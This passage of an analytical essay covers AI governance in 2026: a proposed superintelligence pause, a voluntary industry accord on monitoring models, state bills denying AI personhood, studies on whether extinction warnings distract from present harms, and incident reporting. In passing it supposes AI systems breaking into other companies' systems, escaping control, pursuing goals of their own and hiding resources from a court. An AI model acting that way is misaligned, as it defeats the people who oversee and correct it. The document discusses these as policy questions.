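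This is precaution in Kaminski's sense, and the definition, like Bostrom's, is based on ability. It is also very broad. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The pause would also forbid companies to modify the models it covers, so unless regulators made an exception, a company could not retrain a model to remove a dangerous fault.

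Trump chose a voluntary agreement, a one-page accord that he and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on September 29. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models, partly to ensure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check the monitoring, an outside auditor will check it again, and a board committee will receive the reports. The signatories added that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later.

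MK.ru's *Трамп и главы компаний подписали «морально обязывающие» соглашения о добровольном контроле ИИ* (2026) reports that Trump, when asked whether the accord was binding, said he thought it was morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". An outside auditor is an improvement on a company's own word, but the accord leaves each company to deal with what its auditor finds. The Washington Examiner reported that on October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Three weeks after the "hoax" remark, the government had an accord on controlling AI and an official in charge of the subject, but no federal law on it.

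The task force took its name from an order Trump signed on the day of the accord, which told the federal government to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". In official American usage, the word that Bostrom made familiar now covers all AI, including junk-mail filters. Sanders's bill, in Congress at the same time, uses the word in a different sense and would impose prison sentences for offences involving superintelligence.

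### Self-awareness in state law

None of these measures on loss of control mentions machine consciousness. The subject has returned to American law through state bills that deny machines are conscious. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) reports such "exclusion bills" in twelve states since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

Idaho's 2022 law, passed before ChatGPT's release, denies legal personhood to AI, environmental entities, animals and objects. Its supporters were mainly reacting against campaigns to give rivers and animals rights, and AI was almost an afterthought at first. In North Dakota the sponsor, Cole Christensen, objected instead to groups such as the World Economic Forum, which he said wanted to phase out Congress and the state legislatures, according to Bloomberg Law's *Conspiracy Theories Give a Boost to State Efforts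 to Tackle AI*.

Since 2025 the bills have concentrated on AI, and some make claims about its inner life. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, introduced by Thaddeus Claggett, would declare all AI systems "nonsentient" and say that none may be considered to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". It would also bar AI from marrying, owning property or running a company. Legislators in Missouri and Wisconsin have introduced similar bills. Delvaux's 2016 draft for the European Parliament had allowed that robots might one day become self-aware, whereas Claggett says that AI will "forever and always" be non-sentient.

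The sponsors give several reasons. Claggett cites the doctrine that God made only humans in his image, and has said that a donkey's ability to speak would not make it human. The Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) cites a company that appointed a robot as chief executive, candidates who tried to run chatbots for public office, and teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to AI companions. Cody Maynard, who sponsored Oklahoma's bill, told reporters that AI should have no more rights than a hammer. His more practical reason, given in Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), is that the maker of a self-driving car might blame the software for a crash. Oklahoma's House passed his bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's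 *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

Blame is the best of these reasons, and it was also the main issue when Europeans argued over electronic persons in 2017. But no American court now treats AI as a person, so a company cannot shift its liability to a machine. According to AI Frontiers, the main effect of the laws is to stop judges from recognising AI as a person in future. The post *can ai be conscious in ohio* questions whether the laws would protect children, since a statute calling a chatbot a thing will not make a lonely teenager less attached to it. It also reports that many of the bills share nearly identical wording and that almost nobody organised against them.

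Ohio's bill would also require owners to supervise any AI that could affect safety and to report serious accidents, and calling a system "aligned" would not excuse them. These rules are reasonable and would work just as well without the sentence about consciousness. The drafting is less reliable. The bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm and protects developers from liability for other people's misuse, but it defines "owner" to include whoever creates the system, so a developer could fall under both rules. It also defines "emergent properties" (behaviour that nobody programmed) but never uses the term. KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026) reports that Missouri's Chamber of Commerce complained that the definitions in that state's similar bill would invite lawsuits.

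Some scholars would use legal personhood as a safety measure. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue, according to AI Frontiers, that advanced systems should be able to own property and make contracts so that the law can hold them to account. A system needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so a court that could take these away would give it a reason to obey even if it felt nothing. This is the same reasoning as in Omohundro's chess robot example, and it therefore has the same difficulty. A system that wants resources also has a reason to hide them from the court, and owning property would help it gather more.

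In *The Rights Monster* (2026), Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre, who works at the Future of Life Institute, argue that personhood for today's most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious because of how they are built, and that even a conscious one would lack the right kind of consciousness for personhood, partly because advanced systems now work in swarms. They discuss loss of control separately, under legal personhood rather than consciousness. Ohio's bill combines the two, which is unnecessary because a legislature can refuse AI the right to own property without settling whether it feels anything.

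*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that the states that have denied AI personhood have also declared embryos to be people. A legislature that cared mainly about present awareness would have trouble defending both laws, which suggests that being biologically human matters more to these legislators than being conscious.

New York took a narrower approach in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026. Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot may not produce anything that could lead a user under 18 to believe it "is human, alive, or experiences human emotions". The state can enforce the law by showing what a chatbot told a child, without proving that the chatbot has no feelings. Tech:NYC, an industry group, calls the wording vague and says it could cut young people off from tutoring tools. The law takes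 effect on January 1, 2027, the same day as the RAISE Act.

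## Whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention from present harms

New York's two new laws cover catastrophes and everyday harms, but many critics doubt that governments can usually manage both. In 2016 Kate Crawford complained that fear of superintelligence distracted people from discrimination. That complaint became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

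### The distraction argument

Days after the pause letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues answered it in a statement for DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for their products' outputs. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that focusing on controlling future systems "puts intervention way off on the horizon".

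Ryan Calo worried in 2017 that fears of Skynet would use up policymakers' time. In a 2023 essay for Undark, he wrote that most people who signed the statement on extinction were probably sincere, but that AI companies would gain from it. He argued that talking about a hypothetical threat costs a company much less than fixing biased or intrusive products, and that a product that might end the world sounds powerful. He expected action on extinction to amount to "vague whitepapers", workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

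The full argument therefore has four claims: people have limited attention, stories of catastrophe take some of it from present harms, AI companies gain from that, and present harms end up with weaker laws or less money. The first is uncontroversial, but the second does not follow from it. Someone who reads an article about extinction may have read it instead of the sports news, and may then go on to read about the harms of hiring software.

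DAIR's statement on the pause letter contains an example of concern about catastrophe helping efforts against present harms. DAIR complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing, including the spread of synthetic media. But it also welcomed the letter's proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic media, a measure Gebru and her colleagues had themselves proposed in 2021.

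Others make the opposite charge, that focusing on present harms leaves the largest risk unattended. Brian Haney made this argument in 2019. *Big bang, low bar* criticized a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The paper's title refers to the idea that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people is equivalent, on average, to 80 million deaths.

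That multiplication is only as reliable as the 1%, which nobody can measure. It also leaves out what money can achieve. A million dollars might pay for audits of a lot of hiring software but do nothing about a danger that researchers do not yet know how to reduce.

### Whether companies gain

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rewrote the distraction argument as explicit premises and found most of them unsupported. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the group's examples need checking. They noted that investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but argued that ChatGPT's success explains this better than talk of extinction. They accepted that technology executives are prominent in debates on AI policy, but attributed this to the money and power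 the executives already had. They added that tobacco and energy companies have usually played down the dangers of their products.

Companies' responses to actual bills are better evidence. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the statement on extinction, which committed them to nothing. But OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks that California's legislature passed. This fits Calo's suspicion that companies gave up little by issuing the warnings. It does not fit his expectation that the warnings would lead only to white papers and workshops, because legislators took them seriously enough to pass a bill with binding duties.

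Some critics suspected the pause letter had a different motive, to slow Elon Musk's competitors. Musk had set up his own AI company, xAI, that same month. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute called the idea "quite hilarious" and said Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

### Three experiments with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether stories of AI catastrophe make people care less about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain.

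Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines, all in the style of The New York Times, so that any difference in the answers would come from the subject and not the writing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second and third experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

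The table shows how the ratings of people who had read about catastrophe differed from the control group's.

| What people rated | First test | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

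Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. By the usual standard, three or four would look like real effects through luck alone, so they corrected for the number of tests. Only the two increases in the top row and the increase of 0.18 remained statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction argument, narrowly missed the corrected threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In every group, people thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

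The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss discrimination or lost jobs. But participants can give everything a high rating, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose between issues. The first two experiments also included rankings, which come closer to forcing a choice, although Hoes and Gilardi based their conclusion on the ratings. The experiments also cannot show the effect of months of news, because participants read only five headlines in one sitting.

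*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result as evidence about individuals but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It contrasts the result with the argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, went beyond the evidence in saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was more careful, saying only that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

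Campaigners have found that warnings of extinction are a poor way to get attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign and policy groups that want more public pressure on AI, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. If they are right, warnings of extinction draw less attention from present harms than critics fear.

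### Legislators, newspapers and grants

If warnings of catastrophe were drawing American legislators' attention away from present harms, official reports from after 2022 should show it. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one, nearly all of them issued since ChatGPT's release. They counted how many reports mentioned each risk in a standard catalogue and compared the figures with those for the 65 research documents on which the catalogue is based.

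| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

No committee mentioned AI pursuing goals of its own. The figures count even a single sentence as a mention, so they do not measure how seriously the committees took a risk. States also have more to do with schools and hiring than with national security. Still, the charge that officials neglect the largest risk fits these reports much better than the charge that they neglect discrimination.

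In the state reports, present harms competed for attention with economic growth. The committees discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks, and on agriculture they mentioned no risks at all. Industry also had plenty of influence, and didn't need to talk about extinction to get it. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee, 19 came from companies.

Present harms also compete with one another for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work, found that lost jobs and insecure incomes made up 53.1% of their discussion of threats, against 19.5% for control over people at work. When members discussed regulation, the largest topic was copyright and the creative industries (36.1%), not software that manages workers. The study covered only debates about work, so it cannot show how much time these parliaments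 spent on catastrophe.

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the statement on extinction, four American senators held nine private forums on AI. One was about "doomsday scenarios", and others dealt with jobs, elections, and privacy and liability. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the senators' later request for an analysis of how likely general AI was and how large its risks would be. Congress has passed no general law on either kind of danger, so neither can have displaced the other in legislation.

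The summit at Bletchley Park supports the critics better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, rights and fairness together. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international meeting naturally takes up global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than the loss of local habitats. That explains the summit's agenda, but not why Britain's AI institute gave up work on bias in 2025 and kept its work on threats to national security.

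Newspapers wrote more about present harms than about catastrophe. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to sort the negative effects of AI described in more than 12,000 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. In the American articles, 37.3% covered harm to jobs, equality, culture or the environment, 20.2% covered discrimination and toxic content, and another 20% covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. That last group includes both loss of control and ordinary unreliability, so the share for loss of control alone must be smaller. Fast and Horvitz had found that loss of control was rarely mentioned in The New York Times before 2016. The 2025 study included only articles outside paywalls, and it did not track changes from month to month, which would be needed to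 test whether warnings of catastrophe displace coverage of present harms.

Grants to groups that work on present harms grew. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the yearly amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford's support for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. That November, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects. Nobody has produced figures that show a fall in funding, but the sums might have grown faster without the warnings, and some of these decisions may have predated them, since foundations take months to approve a grant.

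### The Karlsruhe review

In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) asked whether the academic case for catastrophe is sound. In September 2024 they searched two databases, Scopus and Web of Science, for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction", or that mentioned "rogue AI" or uncontrollable AI. They found 233 entries, removed 45 duplicates and narrowed the rest to 110 articles by reading the abstracts. At least two of them read each of these articles in full, and they dropped another 29 as unsuitable.

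In the remaining 81 articles they found many definitions of AI as a competitor to humans, and frequent calculations of when disaster would happen or how likely it was. They think such numbers make guesses look like measurements. Almost none of the articles discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, electricity, investment and the companies that own them. One exception was the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that physical limits and rising research costs would slow any intelligence explosion.

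Bareis and colleagues also report that a "considerable proportion" of the articles tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. One article defines intelligent machines as sentient ones, and another divides the future into the periods before and after AI becomes conscious of itself. So some academics still made the fear depend on self-awareness long after Bostrom and Russell had explained why it need not. The review gives no count, so it is hard to tell how many did. It cites nine articles as examples, at least one of which is about the possible suffering of machines rather than danger to people.

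The choice of databases affects these findings. The review left out books and preprints, where much of the argument about loss of control has appeared, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The search terms also favoured articles with dramatic language. Bareis and colleagues concede that their sample misses some views, but they mean the views of the critics.

The review concludes that catastrophe is a "wishful worry" that policymakers need not prioritise, and that speculation about it harms the regulation of present dangers. Weak arguments in 81 articles cannot establish the first point, because the danger could be real even if those articles argue for it badly. The review has no data on regulators to support the second. It asserts that any resources spent on one possible future must come from something else, which is the claim at issue. Its political examples are also doubtful. It names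 Marc Andreessen and JD Vance among those who brought existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen had ridiculed the fear and Vance had set safety aside in Paris.

### Attempts to end the quarrel

Seth Baum, who runs a small American institute on global catastrophic risks, proposed that the two sides cooperate before their dispute became so public. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), he wrote that "presentists" and "futurists" have a common opponent in researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and give little thought to its effects. Both factions would gain if more researchers felt responsible for what they built. Baum advised futurists to talk mostly about present AI, because researchers and officials were more interested in it. That is a sensible way to win allies, but it does not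 help a foundation choose between two projects when it can fund only one.

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked at the two Cambridge centres, called the division a mistake in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019). They argued that work on current systems can lay foundations for handling more powerful ones, and that the connections between the two sets of problems deserved more study. They wanted both studied, whereas the White House had used a similar argument in 2016 to justify leaving the distant risks alone.

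In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued that people who say "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions: how advanced the technology is, how soon and for how long its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. An issue can be near-term on one of these questions and long-term on another.

| | Biased hiring software | Mass unemployment from current models | Loss of control of a superintelligence |
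|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Exists | Exists | Does not exist yet |
| Effects | Immediate, and can last a whole career | Gradual, and could last decades | Possibly permanent |
| Evidence | Strong | Disputed | Mostly indirect |
| Severity | Serious for those it rejects | Very serious | Extreme |

Mass unemployment is "near-term" if risks are sorted by the technology involved and "long-term" if they are sorted by uncertainty, so the two labels don't settle where it belongs. The table also suggests that many of the disputants disagree mainly about the evidence for catastrophe. Few people would ignore a risk of extinction just because it was ten years away. Critics such as Gebru reject the warnings because they think the evidence is poor. Better evidence would answer their objection, while an appeal to the distant future would not.

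The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tried to join the two concerns in *Two types of AI existential risk* (2025). A "decisive" catastrophe is the familiar kind, in which a superintelligence takes over suddenly. An "accumulative" one builds up from lesser harms such as manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. Each harm weakens a society's ability to cope with the others, until the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived. For example, if faked recordings have destroyed trust in the news and many people have lost their jobs, a disputed election could lead to violence that the country would have avoided ten years earlier.

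If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms also reduces existential risk. But her account is hard to test, because almost any social problem could count as contributing to collapse, and societies also recover from shocks and adapt. Reducing present harms would also not reduce the decisive kind of existential risk, since honest news and secure jobs would not stop a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off of this sort. Removing prejudice from training data is a high priority for someone worried about discrimination, but on some accounts of existential risk it would not reduce that risk at all.

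### One policy for both: reporting incidents

Much of what the public knows about AI incidents comes from the press. According to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026), the OECD's work on incidents in the media can give early warning but is not a full measure of harm. Allaham and colleagues found that 44.6% of the South African articles they studied covered economic, social or environmental harms, against 25.1% of the Israeli ones, so a count based on newspaper coverage partly reflects what editors find interesting. A legal duty to report incidents would give officials a better record of both present harms and catastrophic risks, though it would have to work differently for each.

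A duty to report incidents suits loss of control. When a model breaks into another company's systems, its developer can report when it happened, what the model was trying to do and how people stopped it. California's SB 53 has a similar rule, but it doesn't cover most break-ins that injure nobody. A wider rule could follow aviation, where NASA has collected confidential reports of close calls since 1976 so that investigators can learn from them.

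Discrimination often can't be seen in any single incident. Suppose a program screens 5,000 men and 5,000 women for a job and passes 1,000 of the men and 750 of the women. The women's pass rate is 15% and the men's is 20%, a ratio of three-quarters. American officials treat a ratio below four-fifths as a warning sign. None of the 4,250 rejected women could work this out from her own rejection, and no engineer would have seen anything go wrong. A reporting law would catch the problem only if it made companies compare pass rates regularly and report large gaps. Companies would then have to record applicants' sex and race, which would reduce their privacy.

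The EU's AI Act covers both catastrophic and present harms in its definition of a "serious incident", which includes serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on discrimination. But the duty to report these incidents already applies to developers of the largest models and not yet to makers of hiring software.

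A shared reporting office would still face conflicts between preventing catastrophe and addressing present harms. Engineers would want to keep the details of an AI system's escape secret so that nobody could copy the method, whereas applicants rejected by hiring software would need its figures made public before they could sue. The two kinds of case would also compete for staff. If the office had 20 investigators and sent 18 to examine a break-in, only two would be left for hiring software. Legislators could set a minimum number of investigators for each kind of case, and anyone could then check the office's yearly figures to see whether one kind was taking investigators from the other.
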